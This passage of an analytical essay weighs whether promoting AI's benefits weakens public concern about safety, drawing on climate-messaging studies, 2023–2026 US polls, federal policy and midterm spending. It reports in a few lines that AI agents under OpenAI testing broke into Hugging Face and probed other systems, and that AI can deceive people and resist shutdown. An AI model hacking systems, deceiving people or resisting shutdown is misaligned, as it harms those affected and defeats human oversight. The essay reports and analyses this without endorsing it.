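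The most useful synthesis is *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023), a meta-analysis of 46 studies of hope and climate engagement. Engagement here includes personal action, intentions, support for policies and seeking information. In the 24 experimental studies, texts and exercises meant to raise hope increased engagement by 0.08 standard deviations on average. A typical person who received one would be about as engaged as someone at the 53rd percentile of the control group.

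The average combines kinds of hope that relate to engagement very differently. Hope about being able to act oneself had a correlation of 0.40 with engagement, compared with 0.13 for general hope about climate change and -0.40 for hope based on the belief that climate change isn't a problem. An analyst who measured only "hope" would therefore group people who are ready to act with people who see no need to. But the correlations can't establish that hope causes action or inaction, since people who are already active may become hopeful through their work.

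The experiments support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Messages saying that society can deal with climate change had almost no effect (0.05 standard deviations). Messages that strengthened people's belief that they could contribute raised engagement by 0.18, and in-depth interventions raised it by 0.49, but each of these figures is based on only two results. A follow-up article, *With a little help from my friends*, concludes that the kind of hope most closely linked to action may be hard to create with the short messages that most studies use.

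One result gives writers some reason to mention AI's benefits when they argue for safety. Messages saying that conditions could stay as they are if people act seemed to reduce engagement by 0.18 standard deviations, though the evidence was only marginally significant. An appeal for AI safety that promises only to prevent disaster also tells readers that conditions could stay as they are.

Where hopeful messages worked, hope may not have been the cause. After the researchers excluded one outlier, the messages that raised hope most were not the ones that raised engagement most. *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2023), a review, finds that hope as a belief is consistently associated with engagement, while hope as an emotion is associated with it less reliably. The hope that Amodei wants to inspire could be either kind. An essay that moves readers but leaves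 them no more convinced that success depends on anyone's effort would be relying on hope as an emotion.

Overall, the meta-analysis found no sign that raising hope usually makes people complacent, which counts against the broadest version of the critics' case. It doesn't settle the question of lasting effects or effects on influential audiences, because 21 of the 24 experimental studies measured engagement immediately, and most participants were students or members of the public.

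### News of a technical remedy

Critics also worry that people will become less concerned about a danger if they think someone else is dealing with it. Climate researchers have tested this by telling people about technologies that could repair some of the damage, such as those that remove carbon dioxide from the air or reflect sunlight to cool the planet. *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (Campbell-Arvai et al., 2017) surveyed 984 American adults. People who read about carbon removal in general, or about machines that capture carbon from the air, saw climate change as less threatening, which indirectly reduced their support for cutting emissions. In some cases, the reading also directly increased their support, offsetting part of the reduction. Reading about reforestation did not make climate change seem less threatening.

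*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2016) reports a field experiment with more than 650 participants, some of whom learned that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could partly counter warming. Those participants did more to offset emissions than those who did not learn about it. The data suggest that they saw the spraying itself as a threat.

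The two results are consistent if people think the danger is smaller when a remedy seems clean and effective, but are reminded how large it is when the remedy seems desperate. Some AI developers hope to use AI systems to do much of the research on alignment, and the public could see that plan as either kind of remedy. A message that presents it as a routine engineering step would resemble the descriptions of carbon capture, and would be more likely to calm people than a promise of cancer treatments would.

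### Hope compared with alarm

If hope adds so little, writers might appeal to fear instead. *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) describes a continuing dispute among climate researchers about this approach. Some warn that fear makes the problem look insurmountable and leaves people helpless, while others think people need to stay aware of the threat to avoid a false sense of security.

The broadest evidence on fear comes from outside climate research. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) is a meta-analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 people. It found that messages stressing a danger changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could do something effective about the danger, and when it asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. It found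 no circumstances in which such messages backfired.

The average is more than three times the 0.08 for hope, but the two figures come from studies of different subjects and outcomes. Much of the research on fear concerns threats to people's own health, which they can reduce by, for example, quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. Climate studies have more mixed results. In experiments summarized in Faunalytics' *Impact Of Affective Endings Of Climate Change Appeals*, appeals with pessimistic endings led people to perceive more risk and feel stronger emotions than appeals with optimistic endings. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* reports that social psychologist Robb Willer and a colleague found that very dire warnings led people strongly committed to seeing the world as fair and stable to discount the evidence for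 global warming.

The largest comparison of climate messages suggests that the choice of emotion matters less than campaigners think. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information, and how much of a tedious task people would do to have real trees planted.

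Of the eleven interventions tested, provoking negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by 12.1%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, but by only 2.6%. None of the interventions increased the effort people put into planting trees, and several reduced it. So a frightening post about AI could spread widely without making its readers any more willing to make sacrifices, and the number of shares would then overstate its success.

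### One's own part and the obstacle

In these studies, messages work better when people can see what they might do. People who are hopeful about their own actions tend to be more engaged with climate change. After reading a utopian text, those who believe ordinary people can contribute tend to be more motivated. Fear moves people more when the message also describes an effective response. No single result is decisive, but the results come from different research groups and concern both hope and fear.

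The evidence that people also need to see the obstacle is weaker. In research on personal goals, mental contrasting helps people who expect to succeed, but in the experiment on ideal societies it did no better than a utopia alone. The psychological case for telling readers what they can do is therefore stronger than the case for naming the unsolved problem. Naming it may still be necessary for accuracy and to keep readers from assuming that developers have already solved it.

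### Where the comparison with AI fails

In climate communication, working towards the future people hope for also reduces the threat, because a city that runs on clean energy has cut its emissions. But the AI systems that would cure diseases are the same ones that might escape control, so a reader inspired by the benefits may help to develop them faster instead of making them safer. Even if the studies of utopias and hope apply fully to AI, and every reader becomes more motivated, safety could still get less priority.

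Nuclear power is a better comparison on this point, since the same reactor supplies the electricity and the danger. The finding that praise lowers perceived risk therefore applies to AI more readily than the findings about motivation do. The match is still imperfect, partly because people have lived with nuclear power, natural gas and preservatives for decades. Also, a leak at one gas plant leaves the benefits of the others intact, whereas if people lost control of advanced AI, they would lose its promised benefits too.

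Most people also have little direct influence over how companies build AI. A person worried about the climate can fly less, insulate a house or plant a tree, and researchers can count these actions. Someone worried about AI can avoid a chatbot, but this does almost nothing to make the next system controllable. Their other options are mostly political, such as voting, writing to a representative or signing a petition. Fear appeals do influence occasional acts like these more than they influence habits. But a voter who thinks the outcome depends on a few companies may reasonably feel she has no say, and a message can't honestly give her the sense of personal influence that is so closely linked to action in the climate studies.

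Engineers, company directors and legislators, by contrast, can change a release date, a budget or a law, so a message could truthfully tell them what to do. But this research has hardly studied them. The meta-analysis on hope found just one study of climate activists, and too few studies of political leaders or businesspeople to tell whether its results apply to them.

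## Public opinion and government policy from 2023 to 2026

American polls from 2023 to 2026 show little sign that companies' promises of abundance made people complacent about AI. Concern about AI and support for rules did not fall noticeably while companies were making those promises, and by the end of the period demand for regulation was rising. The federal government did give safety less priority in 2025, but that change came with a new president, and several other causes pushed policy in the same direction.

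### Trends in public concern

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in August 2023, several months after the release of ChatGPT, and then changed little, at 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

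Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* while public concern was flat. Few Americans will have read it, but other company leaders were also promising cures and prosperity. Concern might have kept rising without these promises, so they may have had some effect, but they did not cause a large fall.

In one series of surveys, by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. Most of that drop was matched by a rise, from 50% to 56%, in the share who thought it does equal amounts of harm and good. Promises of benefits could have caused the change, but so could a year of using chatbots without mishap.

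In September 2026, 53% of Americans in a Quinnipiac University poll said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. These results had changed little since March. In November, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). These figures look much worse than Gallup's, but Quinnipiac reported no middle answer, so the wording may account for much of the difference.

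Support for regulating AI grew in 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but majorities of Republicans (61%), independents (56%) and the heaviest AI users also wanted more regulation.

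These trends could still hide a small loss of urgency, such as the slight and uncertain fall in support for regulation in the energy experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. National polls usually have margins of error of two or three points, so a change that small would be hard to detect, and even harder to attribute to companies' promises.

### Hope alongside caution

Americans do want the benefits that AI companies promise. In a late 2025 Anthropic survey, 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer as one of their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 12 points ahead of the next most popular hope. Their most common demand was to make companies legally liable for harm (47%), just ahead of putting safety above growth (44%). Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology develops, the lowest share for any institution listed, while 43% trusted independent experts.

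Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in showing that people hope for AI's benefits. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against a race to AGI and has the opposite interest, but a survey it commissioned found a similar mixture of hope and caution. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 2,000 adults read a description of "expert-level AI", systems that work independently and match skilled humans across many tasks. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, according to 83%, but 56% thought developers should never build such systems, or should build them only after confirming that people can control them and make them safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds an immediate pause until developers had proved the systems safe.

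A larger promise was less popular. Bryson Gillette also asked about superhuman AI, which it described as far exceeding the best human performance at nearly all mental work. Only 58% considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop it, and 64% opposed building it, either entirely or without proof that it could be controlled. The two questions differed in both the benefit and the kind of AI that would deliver it, so the survey can't show which difference reduced support. But a company can't assume that its biggest promise will win the most support.

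People who correctly answered more questions about what AI can already do tended to be both more hopeful and more worried. Among the best informed, 91% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 83% of all adults. The danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop it for 72% of the best informed, compared with 64% of all adults.

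The pattern by age can reverse depending on whether pollsters measure hope and worry together or separately. In a June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, asked voters whether they were more concerned about AI's risks or more excited about its growth. Concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. But *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that measured risk and benefit separately and found that the youngest adults saw the most risk. Among those aged 18 to 25, 57% rated the risk to society at one of the top two points on a five-point scale, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

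Young adults could see more risk in AI and still be excited about it. The surveys were also taken at different times, and one sampled likely voters while the other sampled all adults. Campaigners shouldn't rely on either survey alone to judge which age group a hopeful message might calm.

### Confidence in control

Critics predict that messages about AI's benefits lead people to assume developers will solve alignment. Half of the adults in Bryson Gillette's survey expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and half thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm without proper safeguards. These respondents may be wrong about how developers will behave, but they don't assume that developers will solve alignment.

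Many Americans nonetheless seem unaware of the control problem. When Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 42% agreed at least somewhat and 33% disagreed. Bryson Gillette found that just under half of adults could accurately judge AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that AI can act to stop people from shutting it down.

People who hold these false beliefs about how AI works today may underestimate the danger even if they trust no company and have read nothing about cures. A message about benefits alone does not correct the beliefs, but one that mentions the control problem could. Both surveys took place in autumn 2025, before the widely reported incidents with AI agents in 2026, so more people may now know that these systems can act against instructions.

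### Experts and people with influence

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in the United States. 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that government regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

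Experts may be hopeful partly because their work gives them better information, or because people who like AI choose to work on it. Either way, they were 39 points more hopeful than the public but held almost the same views on regulation. The heaviest AI users in Anthropic's survey likewise held similar views to everyone else on government involvement, but they were less willing to slow AI down. Pew's question on regulation didn't cover slowing AI down.

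A larger difference appears when people have to choose between safety and innovation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented policies that varied at random in whether they promoted innovation or safety, put governments or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the experiment can show how much each one affected people's choices.

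People chose safety-oriented policies 12 percentage points more often than innovation-oriented ones, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. The preference was strong in the United States, Britain and Germany, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. It was also weaker among highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. These people resemble lawmakers and company directors more than the average respondent does, so polls of the general public may overstate the priority that decision-makers give to safety.

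### Polls that state a price

Several pollsters have asked whether people want safety even if it requires tradeoffs. Gallup did so in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's technological position. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reported a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute presented 1,007 likely voters with pairs of policies and arguments for each side.

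| Poll | Alternative or cost in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Slower development of AI | 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Possibly losing America's lead to China | A majority prefer stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation, with users responsible | 78% choose mandatory safety standards, 8% no regulation |
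| Same poll | A ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% choose mandatory standards, 21% the ban |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development, or none until evaluation is possible | 47% would slow down, 30% would stop |

All the polls found a majority for safety, though their sponsors have different interests. In March 2025, Change Research had found a similar majority for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. The same voters also wanted America to keep its lead and slow China's progress, so they cared about what they might lose.

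The size of the majority is less certain. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support ranging from 59% to 78%. Offering a moderate option can also change the result. When voters had to choose between banning a local data center and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%. Campaigners seeking to show support for a ban would have good reason to omit the option with safeguards.

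None of these polls measured how long people would wait for a cure. Eom and colleagues came closest with two statements that mentioned benefits, but both were about whether to create AI at all. Half of Americans disagreed that creating AI is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits", while 27% agreed. Americans were almost evenly split on whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI given the benefits, with 36% agreeing and 34% disagreeing. So most people don't reject AI's benefits on principle, but many feel no duty to pursue them.

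### Washington's turn towards opportunity

Federal policy changed much faster than opinion. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

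The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, partly promotes AI's benefits. It promises new drugs, materials and ways to harness energy, and predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". It also says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan recommends some safety work, such as research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they reach their answers, but it mainly calls for removing rules and building more infrastructure. Amodei had this kind of policy in mind when he wrote that opportunity was driving decisions.

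Congress was less willing to set rules aside. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard".

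The pressure on states had mixed results. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that year after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

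The association also provided one of the clearest examples of lobbying based on AI's benefits. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate uses the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Trump signed his order against state laws a month later, but he had been pursuing less regulation since January 2025, so the estimate at most gave him another argument. The Senate had already rejected a similar policy, and Congress had still not adopted an override a year after the estimate.

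### Money in the midterm elections

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups that favored light national regulation, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. Its backers included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation, 2026), the network's strategist Zac Moffatt describes "an enormous opportunity to continue leading the world in AI" through innovation and responsible policies.

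Its main rival, Public First, which was backed by Anthropic and Amodei, among others, spent more than $63 million supporting candidates who wanted stricter rules. This supports the defense that a company can praise AI's benefits and also work for rules that bind it, though stricter rules might also hurt Anthropic's competitors.

The results don't show that money for either side decided many races. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First supported won. In June, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in the state even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, more than the $8 million Leading the Future spent against him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes how a Republican senator lost despite more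 than $4 million in support from the industry.

Lawmakers may respond to the threat of campaign spending even if the spending wins few races. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, argued that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of working on AI safety at all. By late October the groups were losing confidence in their approach. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that they were changing tactics in response to a backlash in both parties, and that Brockman had already backed out of giving another $25 million.

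### After the agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents had taken part. Other agents intruded on companies and probed government websites. People could now see AI systems acting outside their developers' control, a danger that companies had previously discussed mostly as a future one.

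Trump preferred voluntary measures. In June, before the attack, he had signed an order that let the government examine advanced models if companies agreed. On September 29 he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as having no legal force in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, although several industry leaders were by then asking for a slower pace. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (2026), an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that Congress should act partly because Trump was unwilling to regulate after the hacks. According to the article's Chinese edition, Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with.

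Members of Congress responded with many bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, includes proposals to make developers liable when their agents hack someone, require that systems can be shut down, and set security standards for companies that use agents. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. A pause would slow development much more than an audit would, so its sponsors were asking for safety to have a high priority by any definition.

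The bill that had progressed furthest predates the attack. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The version they introduced in late July, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". In return, states could not impose new duties on developers in several areas the bill covers.

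Democrats then won large majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte. Under the new version, states could keep laws stricter than the federal one, and developers would have to disclose and audit the use of AI to build better AI with little human involvement. More than two dozen members of Congress from both parties formed a caucus to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

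At a debate in Washington on December 1, even the speaker for the technology industry agreed that AI needs more oversight. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the panelists still disagreed about whether national rules should override state rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker from Utah, objected that three years without state laws "is a lifetime in AI". He plans to reintroduce his bill on safety protocols and incident reports, which he withdrew earlier in the year. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, and Trump had two more years as president.

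### Why federal policy changed in 2025

The 2024 election best explains when federal AI policy changed. Companies promised cures and growth under both Biden and Trump, so those promises alone can't explain why Biden signed a safety order and Trump revoked it within hours of his inauguration. The promises might have made Trump more receptive to deregulation before he took office, but he also opposed regulation in many other fields.

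Officials themselves tend to cite competition with China. Swartz notes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, all argued that regulation could make America lose its lead. This reason is partly tied to AI's benefits, because a lead is worth more if the technology is valuable, as Tegmark had warned. But a government might also race because it fears China will gain military power, and that would be a reason to hurry even if AI cured no diseases.

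Competition with China doesn't explain everything the administration did. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. The lobbying seems a simpler explanation for this decision than a wish to stay ahead of China, though defenders of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. By November 2026 leaders of both parties in the House supported tighter limits on chip exports, so fear of China can also lead to restrictions on AI companies.

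Lobbying probably strengthened a policy that the president already favored. The industry's donors had access to officials and could threaten lawmakers with hostile advertising, neither of which required voters to become less concerned. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Such spending is the clearest way a promise of benefits could affect policy without affecting the public. Investors expect AI to be valuable and spend part of their money protecting its development from rules. The records show what they spent and what some of them said, but not whether any official would have acted differently without the money.

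### Why the pressure for rules grew in 2026

Much of the anger over AI in the 2026 elections was about data centers, so the results may not show a public demand for AI safety. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to data centers helped shape important races. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures restricting data centers.

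Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, reports that 65% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in August 2026 opposed building a data center in their community. Giving reasons in their own words, 28% of all respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and one of them wanted developers to prove AI safe before deploying it on a massive scale. People who fear higher electricity bills and people who fear loss of control may vote for the same candidate, but a data center that pays for its own power would satisfy only those worried about their bills.

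Even data centers explain only part of the Democrats' midterm victory. CBS News (2026) attributed it mainly to the economy and a rejection of Trump's policies, and majorities of young, Latino and female voters called the cost of living crucial. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections. The new majority makes stricter AI laws more likely, but its size is a poor measure of how much voters care about them.

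Fear for jobs also pushed people towards regulation. It was the most common worry in Anthropic's survey, at 64%, and people cited misuse such as crime and surveillance more often than AI "going rogue". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC survey from September 2026, in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and as many wanted the same priority for keeping AI under human control. A law that slows AI down could serve both aims. But if support for it comes mainly from job fears, a promise to retrain workers might reduce that support without making any AI system safer.

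Companies often mention productivity among AI's benefits, but workers can hear that promise as a threat to their jobs. This complicates the argument for both sides of the dispute over benefit messages. A rise in support for regulation after years of such promises may mean that people believed them and feared for their jobs. It wouldn't show that hope had made anyone more careful, as Amodei intended, or that the messages were harmless.

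The agent incidents seem to have changed politicians' behavior more than the public's views. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, 82% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll already agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good were nearly the same in March and September. New bills, the White House accord and company calls for a slower pace came after July. The incidents gave lawmakers a specific failure to prevent and made it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction.

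### How much the benefit messages mattered

The prediction that publicizing AI's benefits would broadly reduce the public's sense of urgency about safety has failed so far. Americans stayed concerned or became more concerned while companies described a bright future, and most wanted safety rules even when pollsters mentioned slower progress or competition with China. This concern can't be attributed to benefit messages, because ChatGPT's release, job fears, data centers and hacks all explain it more directly. Americans might also have demanded more action on safety, or demanded it sooner, if companies had promised less.

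Promises of AI's benefits contributed a little to the government's turn away from safety. They supplied some of the language in Vance's speech and the Action Plan, and they gave lobbyists numbers to quote. But the change of president, competition with China and the industry's money would probably have produced much of the same policy even with less talk of AI curing diseases. The public record of these two years contains no documents or testimony clearly showing that an official dropped a safety measure because of a promised benefit, which would be the best evidence that the promises played a larger role.

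The midterm campaigns are also evidence against the idea that belief in AI's benefits leads to a single policy. Leading the Future and Public First both promote AI enthusiastically and get most of their money from the technology industry, but Leading the Future spent it to keep regulation light, while Public First spent it to make regulation stricter.

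## Deciding whether and how to publicize the benefits

In 2026 leaders and backers of AI companies argued in public about whether the industry should talk more about AI's benefits. Most of them wanted to repair AI's reputation, so a writer whose aim is safety can't simply adopt their advice.

### Whether to mention benefits at all

In April Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, complained that some talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, links the complaint to an attack that month on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate, and authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would drive humanity extinct.

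Lehane wanted companies to explain better why AI would be good for people and their families, but he wasn't asking for grander promises. He mocked the prediction that everyone will live by the beach and paint watercolors, and pointed out that several extreme forecasts about AI had not come true.

The investor Gavin Baker was sharper in his criticism on the podcast All-In in August. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Baker blamed Amodei for adding to the public's dislike of AI, which had in turn increased opposition to data centers. He worried that this was hurting AI companies and would make America lose its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) quotes him as saying Amodei should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry".

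Amodei answered on August 15 with a post on X. He said he had written about equally on risks and benefits, and that warnings from AI leaders were not the main cause of the public's dislike of AI. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, because ordinary people suspect companies and governments of constantly finding new ways to exploit them. He thinks a cheerful marketing campaign would not win them back. He writes that the promise of a cancer cure has become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", that the public mostly finds it deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He agrees that it is fair to criticize AI companies, including his own, for not delivering on their big promises.

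Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei saw "early glimmers" of important results in biology and medicine, but promised in his post to avoid empty claims until Anthropic had something to show. Meanwhile, he would keep talking honestly about risks, which he thought was at least as good for public trust as distracting people from dangers they already sense.

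This is a significant change from *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he hoped a concrete picture of cures would inspire people. He has not withdrawn that argument. But if the best-known example now strikes most people as a sales pitch, a writer can't expect it to inspire a general audience.

Both sides can cite polls, and AI is certainly unpopular. Angelo reports an NBC News poll in which 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (Silver, 2026) reports that about 70% of people oppose building data centers in their own communities. Neither figure shows that warnings are the cause, and opponents of data centers mention the environment more often than distrust of AI. The manifesto shows that fear of extinction can play a part in one man's violence, but it is weak evidence about millions of voters.

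The energy experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is better evidence for Lehane and Baker's view. A negative text made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, but a positive text hardly changed their views on that question. So bad news may well damage AI's reputation without good news doing much to repair it.

In surveys, few Americans say they trust AI companies. This fits Amodei's diagnosis, although years of warnings from the same companies could have contributed to the distrust. He cites no survey for his claim that most people find the promise about cancer deceptive. Americans rank curing disease as their greatest hope for AI, but they can want a cure and still doubt the company that promises one. His prediction that a real cure would restore trust remains untested.

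Before Amodei's post, others had argued that companies need to do more than explain. Lehane told Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) in May that bad politics could crush AI companies if they don't find ways to share the wealth they create, as Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has interviewed opponents of data centers in Wisconsin and Michigan, told Qureshi in June that people will keep finding outlets for their anger until they feel they will share in AI's gains. Sharing the gains could make AI fairer and more popular, but it wouldn't make any system easier to control.

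Improving AI's reputation can also work against safety. Baker counts resistance to data centers as damage, but someone who wants slower development may welcome it. The research on nuclear power found that praising a technology makes it seem less dangerous, so a cure that restored trust in AI companies could make people less insistent on testing. Even if Amodei is right about what would win people over, he hasn't shown that they would then give safety a higher priority.

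### Two arguments for less talk of danger

In January 2026, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that pessimism is "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer" and more useful, TechSpot reports. If he is right, publicizing AI's benefits could improve safety just by keeping investors interested.

His argument requires that warnings reduce investment and that the lost investment would have made AI safer. The first part looks doubtful. Anthropic is the company best known for warnings, and Kahn cites reports that investors valued it at $965 billion in May and that its annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times the level at the end of 2025. Its warnings have not left it short of money, though it might have grown even faster with a more optimistic message.

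The second part of Huang's claim depends on what the money buys. He lists safety alongside usefulness and productivity, and some spending does serve all of them, because customers want systems that follow instructions. But a larger data center also brings more powerful systems closer, and nothing ensures that safety research keeps up. A funder who withdrew from safety research because of the gloomy mood would be evidence for his claim. Huang also sold the chips that most AI investment pays for. By March he was putting his view more mildly. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Warning is good, scaring is less good."

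Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, compares AI companies with airlines to argue that they should say less about safety. By the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this custom in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. According to an aviation security expert whom Gioino cites, the whole industry then stopped using the word "safe" in its advertising. Fast Company gives similar advice, arguing that brands such as Apple and Netflix "led with wonder, not worry".

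This may be good advice for selling tickets or telephones. But airlines can leave safety out of their advertisements because the law makes them address it anyway, and inspectors check the planes whether or not passengers think about crashes. The United States has no comparable system for advanced AI, and voters who never hear about the danger have little reason to ask for one.

A writer who wants safety to get more priority therefore has little reason to publish a message only about AI's benefits. Companies already publish plenty of these. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, issued an essay of about 6,500 words on AI's promise. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, treats it as proof that executives have misread the public's anger. Another such essay would add little hope and might slightly reduce the sense of danger.

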